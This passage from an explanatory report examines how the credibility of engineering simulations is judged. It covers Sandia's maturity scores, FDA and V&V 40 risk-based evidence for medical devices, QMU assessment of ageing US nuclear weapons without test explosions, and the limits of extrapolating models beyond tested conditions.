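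These concerns came from the reviewers' experience and from colleagues they consulted, so they don't show how much two teams' scores for the same simulation would differ. Measuring that would require teams to assess the same simulation independently. A separate test would be needed to show whether simulations with higher scores make smaller errors. Blind exercises such as Sandia's fracture challenges would suit both tests, because organisers could collect scores along with the predictions before comparing the predictions with the measurements.

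Oberkampf and colleagues expect accuracy to improve in most cases as scores rise, though not in strict proportion. That is plausible when a team keeps working on one simulation. The link could be much weaker across different simulations, because teams may do the most verification and validation on the hardest problems. A manager shouldn't treat a one-level difference in score as a difference in accuracy unless she has test results for the scale she uses.

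### Credible parts, doubtful whole

Carmakers often build a simulation by connecting submodels from several teams or suppliers. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026), written partly by engineers at Renault and Stellantis, argues that such an assembly may not be credible even if every submodel is. Errors that are acceptable in each part can add up. If four submodels in a chain each overestimate their output by 5 percent, and each passes its error on in proportion, the final result is about 22 percent too high. Feedback between submodels can add more errors, as in the missile's ablating coating.

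Combining the submodels' scores cannot reveal this, because none of those scores covers the connections between submodels. The team could score the whole assembly as a single simulation, but a good validation score would require measurements of the complete system. Barbedienne and colleagues note that such measurements are often unavailable early in a design or when a supplier can't share its test data.

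They also point out that the frameworks rely largely on what model developers report about their own work. Suppliers often deliver submodels in compiled form to protect their know-how, so the buyer receives the scores but cannot check much of the work behind them.

Barbedienne and colleagues propose measuring how strongly each submodel affects the output the decision depends on, so that engineers can concentrate on the submodels that matter. The measurement has to reflect the operating conditions in question, since a submodel that hardly matters in one scenario may dominate in another. Ordinary sensitivity analysis is not quite enough, because it varies individual parameters and doesn't rate a submodel as a whole.

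### What managers gain from the scores

Defenders of the PCMM value it mainly as a way to organise evidence. A 2010 summary from Sandia National Laboratories describes setting target levels for the intended application, then using the gaps to set priorities and allocate resources. Hills and colleagues write that the goal was never really to "grade" simulations, and they shortened "maturity level" to "level" because the full term sounded like a grade. Some staff had treated level 2 as an unwritten pass mark for nuclear weapons work, although results with lower scores often gave decision makers useful information.

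Past assessments partly support the defenders' case. They mostly improved communication within the assessment teams. They helped analysts explain the credibility of their results to customers, or led to changes in a programme, in only a limited number of application areas. Some staff said they had learned a lot, while one complained that "this was a waste of my time, my customer trusts me". People who worked in teams were generally more positive than those who filled in the table alone.

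Suppose the bracket project requires level 2 on every element. The team is one level short on geometry, code verification and uncertainty quantification, and two levels short on solution verification. A manager who has never refined a mesh can see the 0 for solution verification and ask why the team ran only one mesh. The team might be able to address her question within days by running two more, whereas modelling the bolts properly could take weeks. To decide whether to install the bracket, she would still need the predicted sag, its likely error and the amount of sag that would break the pipe.

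## When does a medical regulator accept a simulation as evidence?

In the bracket example, the project team can decide how much evidence to require, but a company that wants to sell a medical device also has to persuade a regulator. In the United States, it can follow ASME's V&V 40 standard and the FDA guidance that builds on it, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Agency staff explained the guidance in a webinar of the same title (2024). Under both documents, the amount of evidence needed depends on how heavily the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do, and neither sets a general limit on error.

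### The steps of V&V 40

The company first states the question of interest, which is the decision or concern that the simulation will help to settle. The FDA wants a precise question about the real world rather than about the model. For example, a company could ask whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst load it is likely to bear, but asking whether the device is safe would be too broad.

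Next, the company describes the context of use. In the FDA's example, the company combines simulated stresses with fatigue tests on real implants. The description has to mention those tests because they reduce how much depends on the simulation.

The company then rates the model risk, which is the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. Like NASA's criticality, model risk combines the model's influence (its weight relative to other evidence) with the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA recommends considering both the severity and the probability of harm when rating the consequence. The risk rating does not depend on the model's accuracy, which the company usually doesn't know yet.

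The simulation's influence depends on the context of use, whereas the consequence depends only on the question. The review *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* describes a simulation that could entirely replace a laboratory test of how well blood flows through a heart valve. The same kind of simulation would only supplement experiments on blood clots and damage to blood cells, so its influence there would be lower.

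V&V 40 divides the evidence into 13 credibility factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists:

- Five concern verification: software quality, code verification, discretisation error, solver error and mistakes by the user.
- Six concern validation: the model's form and inputs, the test samples and conditions, the match between simulated and experimental inputs, and the agreement of the outputs.
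- Two concern applicability: whether the quantities and conditions in the validation tests are relevant to the decision.

For each factor, the company describes several levels of rigour and picks one as its goal. For the number of test samples, the levels might be one, several, or enough for statistical analysis. A medium risk can justify the middle level. If the risk is medium-high and there are only three levels, FDA staff would choose the top one by default, but the company may argue for a lower one.

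The company judges twice whether the evidence is sufficient. Before the work starts, it explains why the planned evidence would be enough, and the FDA recommends submitting the plan for feedback then. Afterwards, it explains why the actual results are enough, which it can still argue even if it missed a goal.

### One pump, two uses

Engineers have been designing centrifugal blood pumps to limit haemolysis since at least 1968, according to *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (2026). Suppose a company simulates haemolysis in such a pump, first for four hours of heart surgery and later for 30 days of support for a failing heart. The pump damages blood cells at the same rate in both cases but runs 180 times as long in the second. A patient who tolerates that rate for four hours could develop anaemia or kidney damage over 30 days.

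| Use of the pump | Role of the simulation | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Chooses the speeds at which to test the pump with blood | Low | Medium | Medium-low |
| Long-term support | The same | Low | High | Medium |
| Long-term support | Replaces most of the blood tests | High | High | High |

The ratings are illustrative. The second row differs from the first only in the consequence, and the third differs from the second only in the influence. The equations, mesh and program are the same in every row, but the company needs much stronger evidence for the third row than for the first.

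| Credibility factor | Possible goal for surgery | Possible goal for long-term support, mostly by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | The vendor's benchmark results | A measured order of accuracy for the options used |
| Discretisation error | Mesh refinement at one speed | Mesh refinement at every important speed |
| Model inputs | Typical blood viscosity and drawing dimensions | Measured ranges, propagated to the result |
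| Test samples | One pump | Enough pumps to show variation in manufacturing |
| Test conditions | One speed and flow rate | The full range, including the worst case |
| Output comparison | The simulation ranks the speeds correctly | The error in haemolysis is within a tolerance set in advance |

A simulation could meet the goal for surgery in the last row even if it predicted only half the true haemolysis. In the FDA's blind pump study, most groups correctly predicted the ranking of haemolysis levels but not the amount.

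Sometimes a new use requires a different model. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* discusses devices that adjust a patient's treatment automatically. A simple patient model may be enough to test how the device handles a noisy signal, as long as the noise is realistic. Testing it on a range of patients may require a more complex model.

### Eight kinds of evidence

V&V 40 implicitly assumes that a company will validate its model with controlled laboratory tests. The FDA wrote its guidance partly because many medical models need other evidence. The guidance defines eight categories of evidence, three of which are explicitly within the scope of V&V 40.

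| Category | What it covers | Explicitly in V&V 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | Tests for errors in the program | Yes |
| 2. Calibration | Agreement with the data used to tune the model | No |
| 3. Bench-test validation | Comparison with laboratory tests | Yes |
| 4. In vivo validation | Comparison with data from animals or patients | No |
| 5. Population-based validation | Comparison of many simulated patients with statistics from real ones | No |
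| 6. Emergent behaviour | Known effects that appear although nobody programmed them in | No |
| 7. Plausibility | Reasons to accept the equations and assumptions | No |
| 8. Numerical error and uncertainty | Estimates for the simulations used in the decision | Yes |

The category numbers are not a ranking, and a company doesn't need evidence from all eight categories. The FDA recommends some evidence on both code verification and numerical error, and some evidence that the model can reproduce real-world data. But some categories are clearly weaker than others. A wrong model can still agree well with data after calibration, and plausibility relies heavily on expert opinion.

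Radio waves in an MRI scanner can heat a metal implant enough to burn the tissue around it. Researchers can't ethically run a trial to find out when this happens, and clinical data are of little use for validating predictions of the heating. The FDA therefore accepts laboratory tests as the comparison for models that make these predictions. To predict heating in patients, engineers put the implant model into detailed models of human bodies. One established set has 15 body models based on 12 people. Laboratory tests can show that the implant model is accurate, but the prediction for a patient also depends on the body model.

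The guidance applies only to models built on physics or other known mechanisms. The agency proposed a separate risk-based framework for AI models that support decisions about drugs (Orrick, *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models*, 2025).

In spring 2026 the FDA still listed the 2023 guidance as final, and the 2018 edition of V&V 40 was still current. The additions so far, such as ASME's knee example, mostly help people apply these documents. FDA's *Workflow for Assessing the Credibility of Patient-Specific Modeling in Medical Device Software* (2025), another addition, covers software that builds a model of an individual patient. V&V 40 is hard to apply to such models because developers validate them with clinical data.

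Regulators have no common worldwide framework. In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies assess most higher-risk devices, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is mainly responsible for medicines. In 2018 the EMA issued a guideline on models of how drugs move through the body. Under the guideline, how closely a model's predictions must match data depends on the model's regulatory impact. This is much the same principle as in V&V 40, though the guideline has no formal risk rating.

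### Simulated clinical trials

*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) defines a simulated clinical trial as a study that evaluates a treatment on a group of computer models of patients. Some of these virtual patients represent real people, while others are synthetic, with characteristics drawn from probability distributions.

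In one such trial, researchers compared two types of breast X-ray on 2,986 synthetic patients, using another program in place of the radiologist. The results compared favourably with those of an existing clinical trial. In another, researchers ran the software of two implanted defibrillators on 11,400 simple heart models. Their results matched those of a real trial, which had contradicted that trial's hypothesis. Both results are encouraging, but the real trials came first, so neither was a blind prediction.

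Researchers who generate synthetic patients usually draw each characteristic independently, because medical papers often report how much each one varies but not how they are related. This may create combinations that no real person has. Researchers can remove synthetic patients who behave unrealistically, but if they do so after seeing the results, they may remove the patients in whom the device fails. Testing mesh refinement on one typical patient is not enough, because the same mesh may be too coarse for another patient's anatomy.

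A company can also combine simulated and real patients. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a method that gives the simulation more weight the better it agrees with the real trial. Suppose a heart lead breaks in 3 of 100 real patients, the simulation predicts a rate of 4 percent, and the simulation can count as at most 50 patients. At full weight, it adds 2 failures in 50 patients, so the combined estimate is (3 + 2)/150, or 3.3 percent. If the simulation disagrees badly with the trial, its weight falls to zero and the estimate stays at 3 percent. The method discounts a simulation more for predicting too few failures than for predicting too many.

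Medtronic's Micra pacemaker is a commercial example. It sits inside the heart, where four small metal hooks hold it in place. The heart bends the hooks with every beat, and a fatigue fracture could take years to appear. The company addressed this risk with laboratory data and 50 million simulations, which varied the loads and the strength of the metal. This account comes from a paper by FDA and Medtronic staff, not an approval document, so it doesn't show how much weight the agency's reviewers gave the simulations.

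An FDA reviewer was asked whether a company could get a device in the highest risk class approved on simulation alone. He answered "in theory, absolutely", but expected it to be very hard. The simulation's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision would both be at or near their maximum. He thought using a mixture of real and simulated patients would be easier.

### A model of a patient on a ventilator

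Doctors wean patients off a ventilator by reducing its support step by step, and some ventilators do this automatically. *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually complete assessment of whether a model of the lungs, the control of breathing and the ventilator is credible enough to test automatic weaning software before any clinical trial. The researchers have not run the simulated trial, and the regulatory decision in their case study is hypothetical.

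They rated the model's influence as medium, because laboratory tests and clinical data would also inform the decision, and the consequence as low, which gives a medium-low risk. A result was acceptable if it met one of three criteria:

- it was within a 90 percent confidence interval
- its average error was at most 10 percent
- where neither of these applied, the researchers could give a well-reasoned justification

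| Test | Comparison data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen and carbon dioxide in the lungs | Published values | Within the 90% interval |
| Effect of blood that bypasses working lung | Published values | Within the 90% interval |
| Response of breathing to oxygen and carbon dioxide | Published experiments | Within the 90% interval; average error below 10% |
| Response to different levels of support | Published clinical data | Average error below 10% |
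| Patient and ventilator out of step | Published observations | Differences below 5% |
| Lung volume over time | Four patients | Typical error of 21 to 118 ml |

In the last and most demanding test, Hennigs and colleagues fitted the model to each patient's early data, fixed the parameters and predicted a later period. For their reference patient, fitting reduced the typical error in lung volume in that later period from 131 to 42 ml. The largest error after fitting, 118 ml, was in a patient whose ventilator pressure setting changed during the predicted period. This case may be the closest to the intended use, because weaning software also changes pressure, though it adjusts a different setting. One patient is too few to tell whether the change caused the error.

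The researchers report errors of 10 to 20 percent for exhaled carbon dioxide. They attribute much of this error to the sensor and consider the accuracy sufficient for comparing weaning methods. That may be reasonable, but the errors exceed their own 10 percent limit, so acceptance seems to depend on the justification.

None of the validation tests failed, but the researchers had not finished verifying the program. In particular, they had not completed a study of whether smaller time steps change the results. They state that all the validation results hold only if the program is correct, and that they will have to re-evaluate them after verification. Sandia's PCMM limits the validation score for the same reason.

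Hennigs and colleagues also scored the evidence from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good) and got an average of 2.15. Plausibility, for which experts judged the equations, scored highest at 3.29, and the test on four real patients scored lowest at 1.58, a difference the average hides. The researchers use the scores only as a supplement and conclude that the model is suitable for medium-low-risk work before clinical trials.

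That conclusion depends on the low rating for consequence. The researchers argue that a wrong decision would not harm patients, because ventilators have alarms, doctors supervise them, and further tests would follow. Alarms and supervision do make harm less likely, but the further tests had already lowered the influence rating, so the researchers count them twice. The FDA wants companies to judge the consequence by assuming that they answered the question wrongly after considering all the evidence. If the question is whether the software keeps each breath within safe limits, a wrong "yes" could injure a patient's lungs. A high consequence rating would make the model risk medium-high, and the researchers say their small patient sample would be a significant limitation for riskier uses.

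### Who decides what is sufficient

FDA staff acknowledge that judging whether the evidence is adequate is "somewhat subjective", and V&V 40 has no formula for deciding. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* suggests comparing the model's error with the gap between its prediction and the safety limit. Suppose blood cells break at a shear stress of 300 pascals and the simulation has been wrong by up to 40 pascals in tests. An error that size wouldn't matter if the prediction were 120 pascals, but it would at 280, because the true stress could exceed the limit. This comparison makes the judgment less subjective, provided the limit is well known and the tests resemble the real use.

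There is a strong case for matching the evidence required to how a simulation will be used. If the FDA demanded the highest level of evidence for every simulation, companies would have little reason to use one to choose test speeds and might guess instead. If it accepted the lowest level everywhere, a company could replace blood tests with a simulation that nobody had compared with measurements in blood. Laboratory and animal tests are imperfect too, so rejecting a simulation doesn't guarantee a better decision.

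The weakness is that the company makes the first assessment of its own model's risk, and a lower rating means less work. The company could understate the model's influence on the decision by adding a token experiment. For example, it might test its pump with blood at one speed and describe the evidence as a combination of simulation and testing, although it has only the simulation for every other speed. FDA reviewers can object when they see the plan, which is a good reason to submit it early. But the agency generally keeps such discussions confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it treats similar cases alike.

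Reviewers could check the influence rating by asking whether the other evidence would answer the question without the simulation. For the pump tested at one speed, it would not, so the influence should be rated high. The consequence rating is harder to check because the probability of harm is often uncertain. When a rating is in dispute, it is safer to plan the evidence for the higher one, since a company can't easily add patients or blood tests after the work is finished.

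## How are nuclear weapons assessed without test explosions?

The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in 1992 and has kept to a moratorium since then, so its nuclear weapons laboratories can't check their simulations by detonating a complete weapon. They still have to report every year on whether each type of weapon would work.

The weapons have changed since they were tested. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that designers generally planned for weapons to last about 20 years, but many were by then close to 30 years old. Their materials do not always age gradually. Engineers replace old parts, but the new ones may not match exactly, because the original weapons were essentially handmade and some of the production lines no longer exist. The National Nuclear Security Administration,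 which runs the programme, has warned that these small changes add up and take a warhead further from the design that was tested.

Engineers can test many parts of a weapon separately, but not the nuclear explosive package, in which a first stage, the primary, drives a second stage, the secondary. The package works so quickly, and at such extreme temperatures and pressures, that some of its behaviour occurs only in a nuclear explosion.

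### What replaced the tests

The laboratories combine four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the laboratories do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Take weapons from the stockpile and examine them | Shows how the parts have aged, not how the whole weapon would perform |
| Experiments | Test components and materials without a nuclear explosion | Cover only a small part of the conditions in a real explosion |
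| Archived test data | Compare models with about 1,000 past nuclear tests | Most tests measured broad results such as the total energy released |
| Simulation | Compute how an aged or altered weapon would perform | Needs the other three for validation |

At least one weapon of each type goes through the Pantex plant in Texas every year for examination, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'* (2025). Sandia has a machine that applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at the same time, because hardware reacts differently to the combination than to each one alone. In subcritical experiments, scientists study plutonium by compressing it with high explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

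*Title 50, §2525* of the U.S. Code requires the heads of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command to assess each weapon type for which they are responsible. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* describes the procedure as it stood in 2009. A design team does the analysis, which then goes through several internal reviews, including one by a "red team" with members from the other laboratories and from outside. The laboratory's director then reports to the secretary of energy. A separate group, which includes retired weapon designers, advises Strategic Command. Finally, the secretaries of energy and defence write to the president about the state of the weapons and whether a nuclear test is needed. The laboratory directors have completed their part every year since 1996, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

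### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began to organise this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), written for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, explains the method with a petrol engine. If the spark is too weak, the fuel doesn't ignite. Above a threshold strength, the fuel burns and releases almost the same energy whatever the spark's exact strength. Near the threshold, a tiny change in the spark decides whether the engine runs, so the sum of squares that worked for the cantilever beam no longer describes the output. The engineer mainly needs to know how far the spark is above the threshold and how sure she can be of that.

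A condition of this kind, which some part of the system must meet for the next part to work, is a performance gate. For each gate, the analyst compares two numbers:

- the margin M, which is the best estimate of the lowest value the weapon will deliver minus the threshold
- the uncertainty U, which covers errors in both the estimate and the threshold

Suppose a gate needs at least 10 units of some quantity. The best estimate is 16 and the uncertainty U is 3. Then the margin M is 6 and the ratio M/U is 2.

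Now suppose a reviewer points out a possible error in the model that nobody had included, with an uncertainty of 4. If it is independent of the other errors, the squares add up:

U = √(3² + 4²) = 5

The margin is still 6, but the ratio falls to 1.2. The weapon hasn't changed, and the earlier ratio of 2 looked good only because the list of errors was incomplete. An analyst who can't show that the errors are independent might add them directly, which gives an uncertainty of 7, larger than the margin.

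The meaning of a ratio of 2 depends on how the analyst defines U. The next table gives the chance that the weapon misses the gate if errors are normally distributed.

| | M/U | If U is one standard deviation | If U is two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed errors only | 2.0 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 32,000 |
| With the overlooked model error | 1.2 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 120 |

Two laboratories could both report a ratio of 2 but mean chances of failure that differ by a factor of about 700, because they define U differently. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* found that in the 2007 assessment, Los Alamos set U at two standard deviations, while Livermore and Sandia used one. Eardley and colleagues also define the ratio differently, subtracting U from the margin before dividing, which gives the gate in the example a ratio of 1.

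Errors may also not be normally distributed. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the ratio must be much higher. Eardley and colleagues give the example of a Lorentzian distribution, for which a ratio of 10 would still leave about a 3 percent chance of missing the gate (taking U as half the width of the peak at half its height). The laboratories don't have enough data to determine the shape of the distribution for nuclear components, so they estimate it from simulations and expert judgement.

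### What the reviewers found

All three public reviews supported the method. In 2005 Eardley and colleagues called it "highly promising" but unfinished. The ratio was between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes the laboratories showed them. The designers changed one component because its ratio was unsatisfactory, accepting a slightly lower ratio elsewhere in the weapon. By the time the National Academies reported in 2009, Los Alamos had used QMU to justify two design changes that should increase the margin of one warhead's primary. The laboratories can also track a ratio over time to decide when to replace an ageing part.

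The reviewers worried most about what the ratios left out. In the 2007 assessment, the laboratories explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead, the energy that the primary must deliver to the secondary. A Sandia representative told the National Academies that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". An unidentified gate has no ratio, however dangerous it is. Concentrating on the known gates can even add risk, because a design change that increases one margin may cause a different kind of failure.

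GAO found that the laboratories had agreed to trust a weapon only if the margin "significantly" exceeded the uncertainty at every gate, but had not defined "significantly". They also disagreed about how to apply QMU. Livermore officials calculated a single ratio for an important failure mode, though they said there was limited scientific support for how they combined uncertainties. Los Alamos officials preferred not to give a single ratio, partly because the Department of Defense might think the method was more formal than it was. Sandia said it had long used its own version of QMU, but officials at the other two laboratories said that Sandia didn't "do" QMU.

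NNSA defended the differences, arguing that scientists can have more confidence in an answer they reach in more than one way. That is a good argument if somebody compares the answers, but three years later the National Academies had seen no organised attempt to compare the laboratories' methods of estimating uncertainty. Nobody could therefore say whether the methods agreed or which was better.

It is also unclear how to combine the results for separate gates into an assessment of the whole weapon. One NNSA advisory group had seen no evidence of a method, even in principle, for calculating an overall probability of success. The laboratories replied that they don't try to calculate one and instead check that the margin exceeds the uncertainty at each gate. Suppose a weapon has ten gates, each with a 1 in 44 chance of failure. The weapon's chance of failure is about 2 percent if the same error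 would cause all ten failures, but about 23 percent if the failures never occur together. Knowing the ratio of margin to uncertainty at every gate is therefore not enough to determine the weapon's reliability. A weapon that barely passes one gate may also have less margin at the next.

The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* reports that in practice the laboratories did not estimate discretisation errors, and that even the most advanced computers lacked the memory and speed to run fully converged simulations with the best physics models. Sandia's own maturity model gives an unknown numerical error the lowest score, 0. Without error estimates, when a simulation disagreed with a past test, the laboratories could blame the physics models for an error that came from the mesh.

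The codes also contained four adjustable parameters, or "knobs", that represented processes scientists didn't understand in detail. Analysts set the knobs to match important features of past tests, so agreement with those tests is weaker evidence that the codes can predict how an aged weapon would perform. The committee called the knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion.

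Much of the laboratories' work on uncertainty consisted of varying the inputs and seeing how the output changed. In the results presented to the committee, the laboratories treated every value in an input's range as equally likely, an assumption that may have no evidence behind it. The committee thought that varying more inputs would almost certainly widen the range of results. It also saw no clear way to estimate, without relying heavily on expert judgement, the error in a simulation of an experiment not yet done.

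Experts decide which gates to list, where the thresholds are and how large the uncertainties might be. The National Academies concluded that QMU "cannot be reduced to a black box of mathematical formulas". The method therefore depends on a small group of people, and those who learned from real tests are retiring.

### The assessment in 2026

These reviews are 17 to 21 years old, so they don't show which problems the laboratories have since fixed. There is a little later evidence about one problem. Schroeder, in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, a 2019 collection, describes a version of QMU that includes an assessment of how much confidence an analysis deserves, but says there were still no formal processes for making that assessment.

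Sandia's director signed her latest published assessment on 22 September 2025 and said she was "absolutely confident in the stockpile". Three independent teams had made their own assessments first. In May 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a Senate committee that the laboratory leaders and the commander of Strategic Command had again certified the weapons, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

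The equipment used for these assessments is also ageing. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) reports that the laboratories' main experimental facilities were on average 20 years old in 2022. NNSA has since identified 46 investments over 20 years to maintain, improve or build scientific facilities. Its projects include better equipment for subcritical experiments and an upgrade to a laser facility used to study fusion. GAO found that NNSA had not fully assessed what it would need to spend on staff, equipment and materials. A shortage of staff could matter as much as ageing equipment, because the assessments rely heavily on expert judgement.

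NNSA now uses machine learning alongside its high-performance computers. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog critical of NNSA, says that Los Alamos and Livermore both report a twentyfold increase in the speed of warhead design calculations. Faster calculations allow finer meshes and more runs, which would help with two of the weaknesses the National Academies found, but they don't supply missing physics or new test data.

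### The argument over explosive tests

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses why nobody was sure what he meant. He had addressed the order to the Department of War, but the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, and it already does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought he meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by senior officials didn't settle the matter.

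In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out full-scale underground explosions, as The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reports. To justify testing, he repeated US allegations that Russia and China secretly conduct underground nuclear tests, and said this puts the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny the allegations, and some experts dispute them. Other supporters of testing make the technical argument that only explosions can show whether ageing weapons still work.

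Opponents expect other countries to follow if the United States resumes testing. Arms control advocates warn that this could destroy the global system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Experts cited in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) say it would also give other countries a chance to catch up in knowledge. The officials responsible for the weapons haven't asked for tests. The nominee to head US nuclear forces saw no need for them and supported the latest certification (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). Wright said in May that explosive testing was unnecessary, but he and the head of NNSA acknowledged that the president could still order it (ExchangeMonitor, *Wright*, 2026).

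QMU is relevant only to the technical argument. A few test explosions alone would do little to establish reliability. If ten tests of one weapon type all succeeded, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at least 74 percent of such weapons work. Showing with the same confidence that at least 95 percent work would take 59 successes in a row. Eardley and colleagues likewise held that the test record was too small for confident statistical analysis and would remain so even if testing resumed.

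A single test could still be valuable if engineers designed it to measure a particular model error, such as the overlooked one in the gate example. A weapon's failure in a test would also be important to know about. But the technical case for testing looks weak on the public evidence, because the people with access to the classified data say they don't need a test. However, their confidence depends partly on the models a test would check.

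Better monitoring could help settle the separate dispute about Russia and China. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026).

### A strong case that outsiders can't check

The laboratories' first advantage over most users of simulations is their archive. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes a classified library with tens of millions of records, including data from nuclear tests, which the laboratory's staff use as the starting point for each assessment. The archive has gaps, because few tests were designed to investigate uncertainties in a particular part of the explosive package, and engineers rarely tested a weapon close to the threshold of failure. But the laboratories can compare their models with measurements from complete weapons, while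 the designers of a nuclear waste repository have no equivalent data.

The laboratories have also tried to stay close to tested designs. The National Academies' *Summary* says that a new warhead could in principle be certified without nuclear tests if it were sufficiently "close" to existing tested designs and the laboratories had a more mature version of QMU. The committee asked the laboratories to find ways of measuring closeness, because a small change in a dimension may matter more than a large change in a casing. The need for such measures has become more pressing because NNSA now has five weapon modernisation programmes and, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, is moving from extending the life of old weapons to building new ones.

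Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other's work with different codes and methods, and the law allows NNSA to set up "dual validation teams" for this purpose. Such checks are more likely to find a mistake than a second review by the team that made it. Errors that both laboratories share, for example because they rely on the same old tests, are harder to catch this way.

The public sees almost none of this evidence. A citizen can't check whether the ratio at a given gate is 2 or 1.2, and has to trust people with security clearances. The National Academies put some of their findings, including details of the performance gates, in a classified annex. The secrecy is justified because such details could help another country build a weapon or find a weakness in an American one. The Academies also concluded that an outside group could review the laboratories' approach but not do its own analysis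 of their results, because most of the necessary expertise is inside the weapons community.

Eardley and colleagues suggested that the government could publish a count of how many of the nearly 1,200 US nuclear tests had surprised the experts, either by failing to give the expected energy or by producing a nuclear explosion when nobody expected one. A historian from outside the weapons programme would do the counting. They estimated about 24 surprises, or 2 percent, from informal conversations with laboratory staff. They contrasted this approach with NASA's claim that a space shuttle had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal crash, when the actual rate turned out to be between 1 and 2 percent. The count would give outsiders a rough idea of how often the experts were wrong when they could check their predictions with an explosion, which today's experts can't do.

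## How far can a model be trusted outside the conditions it was tested in?

The nuclear weapons laboratories try to keep new warheads close to tested designs. Most engineers face a milder form of the same problem, because their predictions usually go beyond the test data in some way.

### Four kinds of extrapolation

The National Research Council's 2012 report on complex models extends the bowling-ball example. Engineers have timed bowling balls, basketballs and baseballs falling from up to 60 metres, and want to know how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. Both the height and the ball are new. The softball's size and density lie between those of the tested balls, but drag also depends on surface roughness, which isn't an input to the model.

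Engineers can leave the tested conditions in at least four ways.

| What is new | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | A fall from 100 metres, after tests up to 60 | An effect that was small in the tests becomes large |
| The combination of parts | A missile's coating, after separate tests of air flow and ablation | The parts change each other's behaviour |
| The quantity | The speed at impact, after tests that measured only fall times | A wrong model matches one quantity and misses the other |
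| The time | A seal's strength after 30 years, when the tests lasted two | Ageing speeds up |

A model can make large errors even at a tested height when it is used to predict a quantity other than the one tested. If gravity in the drag-free equation is adjusted to match the basketball's fall time from 60 metres, the equation gives an impact speed of 28 m/s, whereas the drag equation gives 20.4 m/s.

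When the quantity of interest has not been measured, the National Research Council recommends comparing its sensitivities with those of quantities that have been. Increasing the basketball's drag by 10 percent lengthens its fall by 1.9 percent but lowers its impact speed by 3.8 percent. A single measurement of the fall time with an error of 0.1 seconds therefore leaves the impact speed uncertain by about 5 percent, even if the drag equation is right.

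Predicting ageing beyond the test period is difficult because different laws of ageing can give similar results at first. Suppose a seal loses 2 percent of its strength in its first two years. If it loses strength at a constant rate, it will have lost 30 percent after 30 years. If the loss grows with the square of time, the seal will have no strength left after about 14 years.

### Why a good match does not limit the error elsewhere

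Any model that fits its tests would fit them equally well with an added term that is zero throughout the tested range and very large outside it. The simple machine whose gears slip at high effort was an example.

To put an upper limit on the error outside the tested range, an engineer has to know how fast the error can grow. If the error is 2 percent at 60 metres and can't grow by more than 1 percentage point for every further 10 metres, it is at most 6 percent at 100 metres. The engineer may be able to estimate such a rate from tests below 60 metres, but those tests can't show that it holds above 60, so the engineer has to justify it from knowledge of the system.

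A statistical correction doesn't solve the problem. In one version of the ball example, the council's committee keeps the gravity-only equation and adds a delay proportional to the height. The table shows this correction for the basketball, with the delay fitted at 60 metres and the drag equation used in place of measurements.

| Height | Corrected gravity-only time | Time with drag | Highest speed with drag |
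|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 4.29 s | 4.29 s | 20.4 m/s |
| 100 m | 5.84 s | 6.21 s | 21.0 m/s |
| 300 m | 11.8 s | 15.7 s | 21.2 m/s |

At 300 metres, the corrected equation gives a fall time that is almost 4 seconds too short. In the equation, the ball keeps accelerating, but a real ball approaches a steady speed at which drag balances its weight.

### When physics can carry a prediction further

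The last column of the table also shows how extrapolation can be justified. A fall of 300 metres is five times as long as any test fall. But drag depends on speed, and the basketball's highest speed rises by only 4 percent. An engineer who has tested the drag formula up to 20.4 m/s is barely extrapolating it. For the rest of the prediction she relies on Newton's laws, which nobody doubts here.

Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, turn this idea into a general method. They write a model as

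R(u, τ; r) = 0, with τ = τₘ(u; s, θ) + ε

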